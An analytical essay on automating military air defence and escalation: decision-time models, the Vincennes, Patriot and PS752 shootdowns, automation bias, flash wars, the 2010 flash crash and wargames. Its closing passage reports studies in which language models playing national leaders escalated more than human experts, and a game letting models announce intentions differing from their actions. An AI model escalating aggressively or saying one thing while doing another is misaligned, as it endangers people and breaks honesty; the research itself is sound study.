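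The brigade first gained time by changing a rule. Instead of waiting to confirm a drone's identity, often by camera, crews began to treat an object as hostile if it flew towards the base at a known drone's height and speed, in airspace where no American aircraft should be. A computer can apply the same rule, so automating it is a small further change. But quicker approval would not have saved the three soldiers a drone killed in January 2024 at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. The crew had dismissed the radar contact as too distant, too slow, or possibly birds or rubbish, so better identification might have saved the soldiers.

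Armed groups give rich states reasons to automate, mainly because their attacks are detected late and occasionally because they come in large numbers. But most armies in the Sahel have hardly any counter-drone equipment to automate.

### Equipment that moves from militias to rivals

One documented route into the race is for states to use technology first against armed groups and later against other states. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video, at first from the campaign against the Islamic State. In 2026 it used the system that grew out of Maven against Iran. The Islamic State also prompted the first surge in American spending on counter-drone weapons. CNAS studied the militia and Houthi attacks for lessons, but it wants AI-enabled battle management chiefly for a possible war with China.

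The US Marine Corps has a vehicle-mounted defence against drones, MADIS, that tracks threats much faster than a person can. In March 2025, Anduril won a $200 million contract to make it more autonomous, Defense One reports. MADIS fired at a drone during an exercise in the Philippines the following month. Rivals have to plan for the weapon regardless of why it was bought, as they do for Russia's V2U drone.

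States also adapt equipment meant for use against other states to fight armed groups. The US Navy bought the Phalanx to stop other states' missiles, long before ground forces used a version of it against insurgents' mortars. Armed groups may therefore only add to demand that rivalry between states had already created.

Kempkey and colleagues expect smaller wars to intensify competition in military AI, but they leave open whether this makes war between great powers more likely. They also note that much of the investment may have little to do with any particular war. Their main example is Ukraine, where two states are fighting, so it provides little evidence about armed groups. Fighting armed groups could plausibly speed up the race between great powers, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that equipment moves.

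### A reply that hits a sponsor or a bystander

An automated response to an armed group's attack could plausibly kill a third state's soldiers, though no case is well documented. Shooting down a drone above one's own base seldom endangers another state, but firing back at the launch site might, because advisers from the state sponsoring the group could be there. Kempkey and colleagues warn that autonomous weapons in proxy wars could misidentify targets or attack a great power's forces. They point to Sudan, where at least six outside states support the warring sides.

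Armed groups can also exploit the rules a machine would apply. Militias in the Middle East programmed drones to fly along the corridors that American aircraft used for landing. A machine that spared everything in those corridors would let the drones through, but a stricter rule would endanger the aircraft. Even with people deciding when to fire, American forces shot down one of their own fighters during the Red Sea campaign, and a neutral state's aircraft would run a similar risk.

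So far, people have taken days to decide whether to punish a group's sponsor. Five days after the attack on Tower 22, the United States struck Iranian forces and allied militias in Iraq and Syria, but not Iran itself. Sponsors rarely control a group completely, so a government that wants to avoid a larger war can treat an attack as the group's own doing. Kempkey and colleagues count this incomplete control among the reasons proxy conflicts stayed limited during the Cold War. An automatic counter-attack on a launch site could kill the sponsor's soldiers before anyone had considered blaming only the group.

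### An attack that looks like a state's

Armed groups have already drawn states into conflicts that unfolded at human speed. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and struck targets there 15 days later. The two countries then fought with missiles and drones for four days before a ceasefire. Both governments had plenty of time to think, so time alone doesn't prevent such a conflict.

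The idea that an armed group could provoke an exchange of strikes between two states' automated systems is speculative. The group would have to make its attack on one state look like the other's. The attacked state's system would then have to strike across the border without human approval, and the other state's system would have to strike back before anyone had checked who was responsible. No government has publicly authorized its systems to strike across a border without human approval.

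Imitation is probably the easiest part, because Iran's allies fly Iranian-made drones and radar can't identify who launched them. On 15 September 2026 Saudi media reported that the Houthis had tried to strike Mecca with drones. The Saudi government called this a breach of every red line, but the Houthis denied threatening holy places, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США и хуситы ударили по рукам* (2026). Turkey and Pakistan had signed a defence pact with Saudi Arabia the month before. At first they only condemned the attacks on the kingdom, according to Ynetnews' *US-Houthi talks focus on Red Sea shipping and Bab el-Mandeb* (2026). Officials in both countries said the alliance wasn't ready to operate and that Riyadh hadn't asked for help. They couldn't have used these excuses if the alliance's response had been automated.

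### A model of escalation from small wars

In their August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues model how smaller conflicts, including those with armed groups, could lead to war between great powers. Their model of direct escalation multiplies four terms:

Risk = C × I × E × (1 − D)

C is the rate of conflicts that could plausibly draw in great powers, I is the share of those in which great powers back opposing sides, E is the share of those that escalate towards direct confrontation, and D is the share of escalations that diplomacy or restraint defuses. The paper calls the result a probability, but it is an expected number of wars in a given period because C is a rate.

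To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there are ten such conflicts a year, great powers take opposing sides in 20% of them, 10% of those escalate, and diplomacy defuses 95% of the escalations. That gives 0.01 great-power wars a year, or one per century. Now suppose shorter decision times raise the share that escalates (E) from 10% to 12% and lower the share defused (D) from 95% to 90%. The rate rises to 0.024 a year, or one war about every 42 years. Most of the increase comes from the small change in D, which doubles the share of escalations that diplomacy fails to defuse. Kempkey and colleagues don't estimate the overall risk.

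A separate model covers indirect effects. It multiplies the usual rate of crises between great powers by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and by a factor for how much smaller conflicts destabilise relations. A factor of 1 means the smaller conflicts have no effect.

Shrinking decision time raises E in the direct model and the chance that a crisis becomes a war in the indirect one. Kempkey and colleagues therefore list decision time among five variables that most deserve further research and intervention. They judge the escalation rate "somewhat likely" to rise in the near term, partly because of shorter decision times, and "likely" to rise as AI systems become more capable. They also think it somewhat likely that the ability to de-escalate will get worse, although AI could improve early warning and crisis management.

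These judgements are about the direction of change, not its size, and the paper says the increase from proxy conflicts may be small. They also assume that armed groups and smaller states will get sufficiently capable AI. The models leave out interactions between the routes to war, and the paper may count the spread of AI more than once.

An obvious objection is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy conflicts led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful crisis management, which relied on established communication channels, hours to decide, recognised nuclear red lines and sponsors' loose control of their proxies. The record is also too short to rule out a serious risk. If each of 40 independent conflicts had a 5% chance of causing such a war, there would still be a 13% chance that none did. But we also can't conclude from the absence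 of such wars that the risk was that high.

Kempkey and colleagues cite Altmann and Sauer for the claim about decision time, but the escalation mechanisms Altmann and Sauer describe require autonomous forces on both sides. Those mechanisms support the worry about what happens once two great powers confront each other. They don't show that a group without autonomous weapons could cause that confrontation.

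### Deterrence and restraint with armed groups

States restrain one another by threatening retaliation, talking during a crisis and answering restraint with restraint. Retaliation deters only an identifiable attacker with something to lose. A group that moves between villages has few fixed assets and may gain recruits when the state hits back. Deterrence is unreliable between states too. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally, and the commitment failed to prevent escalation in 41% of them.

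A hotline works only if the person who answers can give orders that fighters will obey. Many armed groups have splinter factions or semi-independent cells, and governments often ban contact with the groups. Reciprocal restraint can also fail, because a state facing several groups with the same drones may punish the wrong one.

The Houthis are the best recent exception. In May 2025, after seven weeks of American bombing, they and the United States agreed not to target each other, according to TRT World's *US, Yemen's Houthis reach ceasefire agreement*. Oman mediated the deal, which apparently left the Houthis free to keep attacking Israel. The United States had designated them a terrorist organisation two months earlier but kept negotiating. It had used a channel to them since 2015, at first mainly to free American hostages, according to Kommersant.

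The ceasefire held after the Houthis seized a strategic stretch of the Red Sea coast in September 2026. Days later, they met American officials at the US embassy in Muscat (Azhari, Cornwell and Slattery, 2026, *U.S. officials met Iran-backed Houthis in Oman over the weekend, sources say*). They said they would keep to the ceasefire and did not intend to attack American ships, according to Ynetnews. A Yemeni official added that they had promised to spare all other commercial ships except Saudi ones. Since the ceasefire, the Houthis have continued to attack shipping near their coast but appear to have avoided American vessels.

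Both sides gained something from the deal, although President Trump said in 2025 that the Houthis had "capitulated". The United States stopped bombing, and in 2026 it told Saudi Arabia it would not intervene directly in the war. The Houthis also resemble a state more than most armed groups do. They have held Yemen's capital since 2014, their leaders can negotiate through a representative in Muscat, and American aircraft had more than 1,000 targets to hit. A scattered group such as JNIM would be much harder to threaten or bargain with.

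Restraint of this kind reduces how often American crews come under attack, but it gives them no more time to respond if an attack comes. So a captain passing through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, still has reason to keep the ship's automatic defences switched on.

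## What is lost when the time to decide shrinks

Leaving a ship's automatic defences on does no harm as long as the radar correctly identifies what is approaching. When it doesn't, the crew needs time to discover the error. They can check a second sensor, which takes a few seconds if the display is on the next console. They can consult someone who knows more, such as a controller with the day's flight schedule. They can radio the unknown aircraft to ask who it is, though this only helps if the pilot is listening. They can also wait, because an airliner that keeps climbing looks less like an attacker the farther it flies.

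### What a second look is worth

Suppose that one unidentified radar contact in 1,000 is an attack, and that a sensor raises the alarm for 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless contacts. Out of 100,000 contacts, the 100 attacks set off 99 alarms and the 99,900 harmless contacts set off 999. Although the sensor is right about 99% of contacts, only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are for attacks, because harmless contacts are so much more common.

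With more time, the crew can consult a second, equally accurate sensor whose errors are independent of the first one's. It confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks but only 10 of the 999 false alarms, so when both sensors raise an alarm, the probability of an attack is 91%. If the second sensor raises no alarm, the probability falls back to 0.1%, its level before the first alarm.

A crew that fires on every first alarm stops 99 attacks but also shoots at 999 harmless contacts. If it waits for the second sensor, it stops 98 attacks and shoots at 10 harmless contacts.

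Even at a probability of 9%, firing on a single alarm makes sense for anyone who thinks that being hit is more than about ten times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft, and a captain responsible for several hundred sailors may well think so. If the crew also believes, from intelligence reports, that one contact in ten is hostile, a single alarm raises their estimate to 92%. A warning of an imminent attack can thus have the same effect on a crew as a second sensor, whether or not the warning is correct.

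The second sensor is much less useful if it shares faults with the first. Both may use the same software or rely on the same operator to aim them. The table shows what two alarms mean when some of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Probability of an attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| One in ten | 47% |
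| Half | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Even a small overlap between the causes of false alarms in the first and second looks makes the second look much less useful. If all the false alarms have a common cause, the crew uses up its time on a second look and learns almost nothing.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found from the ship's data tapes that 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of that time, and a gunfight with Iranian small boats took most of his attention. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command,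 estimated that the captain had less than a minute to decide.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, correctly showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code throughout. But the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The mistake probably began when an operator left his identification equipment trained on the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had taken off. He picked up a military code, perhaps from an aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14. Later another sailor kept reporting that the aircraft was losing height, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously makes the evidence fit what he expects. The crew had reason to expect an attack, because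 they had received intelligence warnings of one that weekend and Iran had recently moved F-14s to the same airfield.

The crew sent nine radio warnings, five of them on a military frequency, but the airliner's pilot was busy with the climb and probably wasn't monitoring the civilian distress channel. Rogers had planned to fire at a range of 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals of its own. The officer advising him on air threats had at least a minute and a half to check the aircraft's altitude on the console directly in front of him, but never did. He testified that he had trusted colleagues he knew to be reliable. Another American warship, USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile only seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

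Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He reasoned that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and that Rogers had no time to resolve the remaining doubts.

Lack of time explains fairly well why the false reports went unchecked, but not why people made them, since reading the altitude would have taken a few seconds. Divided attention and a strong expectation of attack seem at least as important. The American officers who ran the inquiry were judging their own navy and found nobody culpable, so their account of how little Rogers could have done deserves some caution.

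### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The crew of the Vincennes made a mistake even though their computer was right, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, accepted mistakes made by their computers. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British and an American aircraft and killed three crew members.

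The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars (the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*). The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had failed, and the battery had no link to its headquarters because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

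US Central Command stressed the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British put more weight on how the Army had set up the system. The key factors they identified were the Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training (FlightGlobal, 2004).

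On 2 April two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Their judgements were hardly independent, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and classification software and the command centre relied on their reports, but their agreement must have looked like confirmation. The staff also thought they had to hurry. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators wrote that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" once both batteries had reported an incoming missile.

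The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days in which the Patriots engaged nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The two mistaken shootings amounted to about one in every 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of the American engagements because real threats were so rare. Most alarms in the earlier example were false for the same reason. The board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This design was meant for a heavy missile attack and was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

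Hawley traces the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software could misclassify what it was tracking, but operator training never covered this. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its units adopted a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The need for speed was a good reason to automate the system, but training and design were the main causes of the accidents. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to question the system, and the Army had taught its operators not to question it.

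### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence battery shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the battery's crew had recently moved it and failed to realign its radar with north, an error of more than 100 degrees. The airliner therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from the south-west when it was climbing away from the airport.

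The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message didn't get through. He fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft. The general in charge of the Revolutionary Guards' missile forces said the operator had only ten seconds to decide, though the general had an obvious interest in stressing how little time there was.

The battery's rules already had the safer default, since an operator who couldn't reach the command centre was not allowed to fire. The procedure failed because one frightened person with a misaligned radar could ignore it. He expected an American counter-attack and probably put the chance that any contact was hostile far above one in 1,000. The main causes were the misalignment, the broken link and the decision to keep the airspace open to airliners that night. More time might well have saved the aircraft, since a call to the airport's controllers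 would have shown whether it was hostile.

### India's stray missile, 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile, widely reported to be a supersonic BrahMos, during what its defence ministry called routine maintenance. The missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu, 124 km from the border. Pakistan's military said it had started tracking the missile while it was still in India, and that the missile spent 3 minutes and 44 seconds in Pakistani airspace. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. An Indian inquiry blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them.

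Rogers had about the same few minutes, but Pakistan was safer because nothing forced it to respond within them. The two countries were not in a crisis, a single missile could not disarm Pakistan, and its forces could retaliate just as well the next day. So its government waited, examined the wreckage and demanded an explanation. India admitted the accident two days later. If Pakistan had answered every incoming missile automatically, it would have retaliated before that admission. Nuclear early-warning systems have also produced false alarms, with far less time to wait.

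### How far people trust a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for or acting on contrary evidence. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz gives the example of software that is right 80% of the time but that people treat as if it were right 95%. He adds that the problem can get worse as software improves, because people rely little on an algorithm that is no better than a coin toss but find it much harder to challenge one that is right nine times out of ten.

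Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest military experiment on the subject in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

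People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that further knowledge corrects this.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because changing one's answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, and guessing would have averaged 2.5, so it was reasonable to listen to a well-tested adviser. A better measure is whether people changed their answers in the right direction. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which supports the case for training.

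The experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds had both a shorter limit and a more obscured aircraft. The participants were also civilians with nothing at stake. They trusted a well-tested human analyst slightly more than a well-tested algorithm, and the officer on the Vincennes deferred to his shipmates, so people don't defer only to advice from machines.

The newer military work consists of case studies. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined Army and Navy air-defence incidents and accidents involving cars and airliners. They argue that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and that training, design and procedures can reduce it. Case studies of accidents can show how the bias arises but not how often, because nobody investigates the cases where a crew trusted the machine and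 it was right.

### When approval becomes a formality

The Cipher Brief argues that a machine saves little time if a human reviewer repeats its work, but that it is unclear what the review adds otherwise. It accepts that some reviewers do catch errors, including obvious ones that AI is bad at recognising.

The two-sensor calculation shows that a reviewer can be useful without redoing the whole analysis, provided the reviewer approves real attacks much more often than false alarms. If the two approval rates are nearly the same, approval is a formality. Suppose a person approves 99% of the real attacks that the first sensor flags but also 90% of its false alarms. The probability that an approved target is a real attack is then 9.8%, barely higher than the 9% before the review.

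A reviewer who sees only the machine's conclusion has nothing to add to it, however long the review takes. People staffed the Patriot command centre, but they judged the F/A-18 on the batteries' reports. Someone with a flight schedule or an independent radar might need only 15 seconds to add information, but could not do it in a few seconds.

Armed forces could test for this by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. A high approval rate in real operations proves little, because the machine may have been right. After the Patriot accidents, the Defense Science Board called for similar training, with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises", according to an unclassified extract that Hawley quotes. Reviewers also need permission to refuse, because a crew that expects punishment for letting a missile through, but not for shooting too soon, will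 approve almost anything.

### When automation gives time back

Horowitz argues that software could also give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a missile launch by recognising it sooner. They could then deliberate instead of relying on the snap judgements that pressure encourages. He points out that tired, angry and badly trained people make fatal mistakes too. In the interview, he says that machines should be compared with whoever did the job before and how well they did it.

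The Vincennes is good evidence for his view. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The large screens in front of him showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended considering a display that showed whether it was climbing or descending. With that small piece of automation, Rogers would not have had to depend on a sailor who was yelling, by one account.

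Faster detection lengthens the decision window only if slow detection was using up the time. In the earlier example of a missile flying at 900 m/s, software that forms a track in two seconds instead of ten would lengthen the operator's window from 8 seconds to 16. But the Vincennes first detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off, and no software could have detected it in flight any earlier. Crowe noted that the Aegis radar's long range normally gives a crew extra time to think, but that operating close to an airfield takes away much of that time.

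Faster software gives a navy's captains more time for judgement only if the navy also tells them to hold fire a little longer. If it leaves its firing rules unchanged, it may only shoot sooner. An opponent can also cancel the gain with a faster missile. One flying at 1,200 m/s would cut the improved window from 16 seconds back to 8.

Automation reduces errors where the signals are clear, few friendly objects are nearby, and people would otherwise have to watch a screen for hours. People do better when they have information the machine lacks and time to use it. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriots succeeded against at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles they engaged, and that no missile caused damage or deaths. But the system was poor at identifying friendly aircraft.

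One possible compromise, letting the software fire on ballistic missiles but requiring a person's approval for anything that could be an aircraft, might not have protected White. The Patriot software had classified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so it could have fired on him without that approval.

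## Automated forces reacting to each other

The mistaken shots at the Tornado, White's F/A-18 and the two airliners each ended with the loss of one aircraft, because nothing on the other side fired back automatically. If both sides have weapons that respond automatically, a mistaken shot can trigger return fire. The force that made the mistake is then under attack, so its weapons would be responding to a real threat if they fired again.

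A flash war is hypothetical fighting that automated systems start or escalate by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. The first day of the American campaign against Iran was also very fast, but people had ordered that attack and could have paused it. In a flash war, nobody would have decided to fight, or at least not on that scale. This affects how governments can prevent one, because the threat of retaliation may deter a leader who is weighing an attack, but two automated forces firing at each other are already retaliating.

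### Two swarms and a glint of sunlight

Altmann and Sauer describe how a flash war could begin. In a severe political crisis, two governments that fear war have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. An attack at such short range would leave a fraction of a second to respond, so software has to control the response. A sensor picks up a glint of sunlight, and the software misclassifies it as a rocket flame. The swarm can dodge, or it can shoot before it loses its drones. If it shoots, the other swarm is under real attack and has to dodge or shoot too. An unexpected manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the same sequence.

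Large swarms make a false alarm more likely. Suppose each drone wrongly detects a launch once in 10,000 hours of flight. Two swarms of 100 drones, flying continuously, would then produce a false alarm every 50 hours on average, or about seven in a two-week standoff. Requiring several drones to agree would remove most random errors, but far fewer of the errors caused by sunlight, which can fool many identical cameras at once.

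Altmann and Sauer argue that armed forces can't test this interaction in advance and that its outcome would be unpredictable. One obvious obstacle to testing is that the interaction depends on the opponent's software as much as on their own. They cite a civilian precedent in which two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million in April 2011.

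Two simple rules are enough to produce such a price. If one seller always charges 25% more than the other, and the other always charges 1% less than the first, the price rises by almost 24% with every round. Either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price. On Amazon the price rose over weeks, so one of the sellers had time to step in before anyone bought the book.

### What makes an exchange grow

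Two armed forces could end up like those sellers. Suppose each response is k times as large as the act it answers, measured for example in missiles fired. Then:

Size of the nth response = size of the first act × kⁿ

If k is 1.2, so that each response is 1.2 times as large as the act before it, the 26th response is the first to exceed 100 times the original act. Reaching it takes 52 hours if responses are two hours apart, which is enough time for commanders to confer and send orders, and 52 seconds if they are two seconds apart. If k is 0.9, the exchange dies out at either speed even if nobody intervenes, and all the acts together add up to ten times the first.

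The response rule therefore determines whether the exchange grows, and the speed of the exchange determines whether anyone has time to stop it. The table compares leaders who need a day to stop a slow exchange with leaders who need a minute to stop a fast one.

| | Responses before people stop it | Last response if k = 1.2 | Last response if k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response every two hours, stopped after a day | 12 | 9 times the first act | 0.28 times |
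| One response every two seconds, stopped after a minute | 30 | 237 times the first act | 0.04 times |

The second group of leaders acts 1,440 times faster than the first, and its exchange grows far larger even with k at 1.2. But acting slowly doesn't guarantee peace. In the summer of 1914, more than a month passed between the assassination in Sarajevo and general war. European governments had many chances to intervene in that time, but most chose to escalate.

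A rule that sounds moderate can still have a k above 1. Suppose both forces program their software to fire one missile for each one it detects, but the software counts some debris and decoys as missiles, so it registers 12 missiles for every 10 real ones. Each force then believes it is responding in proportion, but k is 1.2.

The two sides may also follow different rules. Whether the exchange grows or fades then depends on the product of their two values. If one side answers with 1.5 times what it receives and the other with 0.6 times, each full round multiplies the violence by 0.9, and the exchange fades. Restraint by one side can be enough to stop the escalation, although that side has to accept heavier attacks than it returns.

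In reality, k would change during the exchange. Two swarms might barely respond to the loss of a few drones but respond much more strongly once a missile hits a crewed ship. A swarm that dodges but never shoots back has a k of zero, however quickly it reacts.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The term "flash war" echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. These figures come from the final report by the SEC and CFTC, the US regulators of shares and futures.

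The regulators traced the fall to one investor who was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect an existing holding. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time. This time the program sold more than ten times as fast. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to a passage of the regulators' report quoted in *The Flash Crash*.

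High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the rule required the selling program to sell more, even though the heavy trading did not mean there were plenty of buyers.

The feedback model describes this loop fairly well. If every contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading within a minute, the program's next sale is 0.09 × m times its last. Its sales shrink if m is 10 and grow if m is 12. According to the extract in *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators concluded that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, meaning a ready supply of buyers and sellers.

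By 2:45:28 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic five-second pause. Buyers then returned and the price recovered.

The disruption was worse in shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to trade held back because of their own automatic safety limits, which protected each firm but worsened the disorder for everyone else. With so few serious offers left, some shares traded for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000, WatersTechnology reports.

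In 2015 American prosecutors complicated the regulators' account when they charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake sell orders that had added to the selling pressure that day.

The crash is good evidence that automated rules can interact badly even when each makes some sense by itself, but it is weak evidence about war, because states have no regulator above them that could impose a pause. Markets have other advantages. Exchanges cancelled many of the most absurd trades afterwards, and investors looking for bargains had a selfish reason to stop the fall. Small crashes and interventions happen daily, according to Altmann and Sauer, so regulators get a lot of practice, while navies have no comparable way to practise with their enemies.

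The comparison also exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a missile takes time to reach its target and can't be reused, while a sell order arrives almost instantly and costs almost nothing to send.

### War games with human players

No war has yet shown how automated forces would react to each other, so researchers have used wargames to study how they might. The best known is in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It was set in a future where China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the central question was whether escalation can happen at machine speed if decisions do.

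The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, recounts the moves. The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China merely watched.

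China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, on the advice of its AI. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China responded with a large missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties. The American players said they would have considered striking China's carriers next.

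RAND reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Wong said the players had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but the first deaths made it "a different game".

The players' moves look less like a flash war than that finding suggests. The allies sank the submarine because the players decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable, and the autonomous missile defences at the Senkakus triggered no escalation. The game better illustrates the danger that people will misread an action that an AI system recommended, as they did with the lone destroyer, or attack uncrewed vehicles too readily because nobody dies at first. RAND also ran only one game, with one group of players,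 and did not run the same crisis without AI for comparison.

RAND's observation that the risk of escalation depends on who decides and who is exposed seems more useful. It suggested that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can hold back and losing a machine creates little pressure for revenge. The opposite arrangement, with machines deciding and people in the line of fire, is the most dangerous. In the game, the allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. The drawback of the allies' caution was that it left China to decide when to escalate.

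In early 2023 CSIS ran a more controlled experiment, described in its *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS had scripted the rival's moves to become steadily more aggressive. It randomly divided the players into two groups, gave one information about the rival's AI capabilities and left the other uncertain about them. In the first round each player chose three responses from a list of 24, ranging from diplomacy to military measures.

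The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each combined several kinds of response rather than relying on military force alone. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. It adds that wars are rare in the historical data, so a system trained on that data should be unlikely to predict one. It also argues that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision in a crisis to AI.

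But a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed. With about 15 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of something like 50 percentage points or more in the share choosing a given option, say 25% against 75%. CSIS also varied only what the players knew about the rival's AI, and gave neither side weapons that fired on their own. Letting such weapons decide when to return fire would be enough for a flash war, even if leaders kept every other decision.

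### Language models as national leaders

More recent games replace the players with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording, according to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London.

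In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Payne also built in accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had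 the accident knew it was one.

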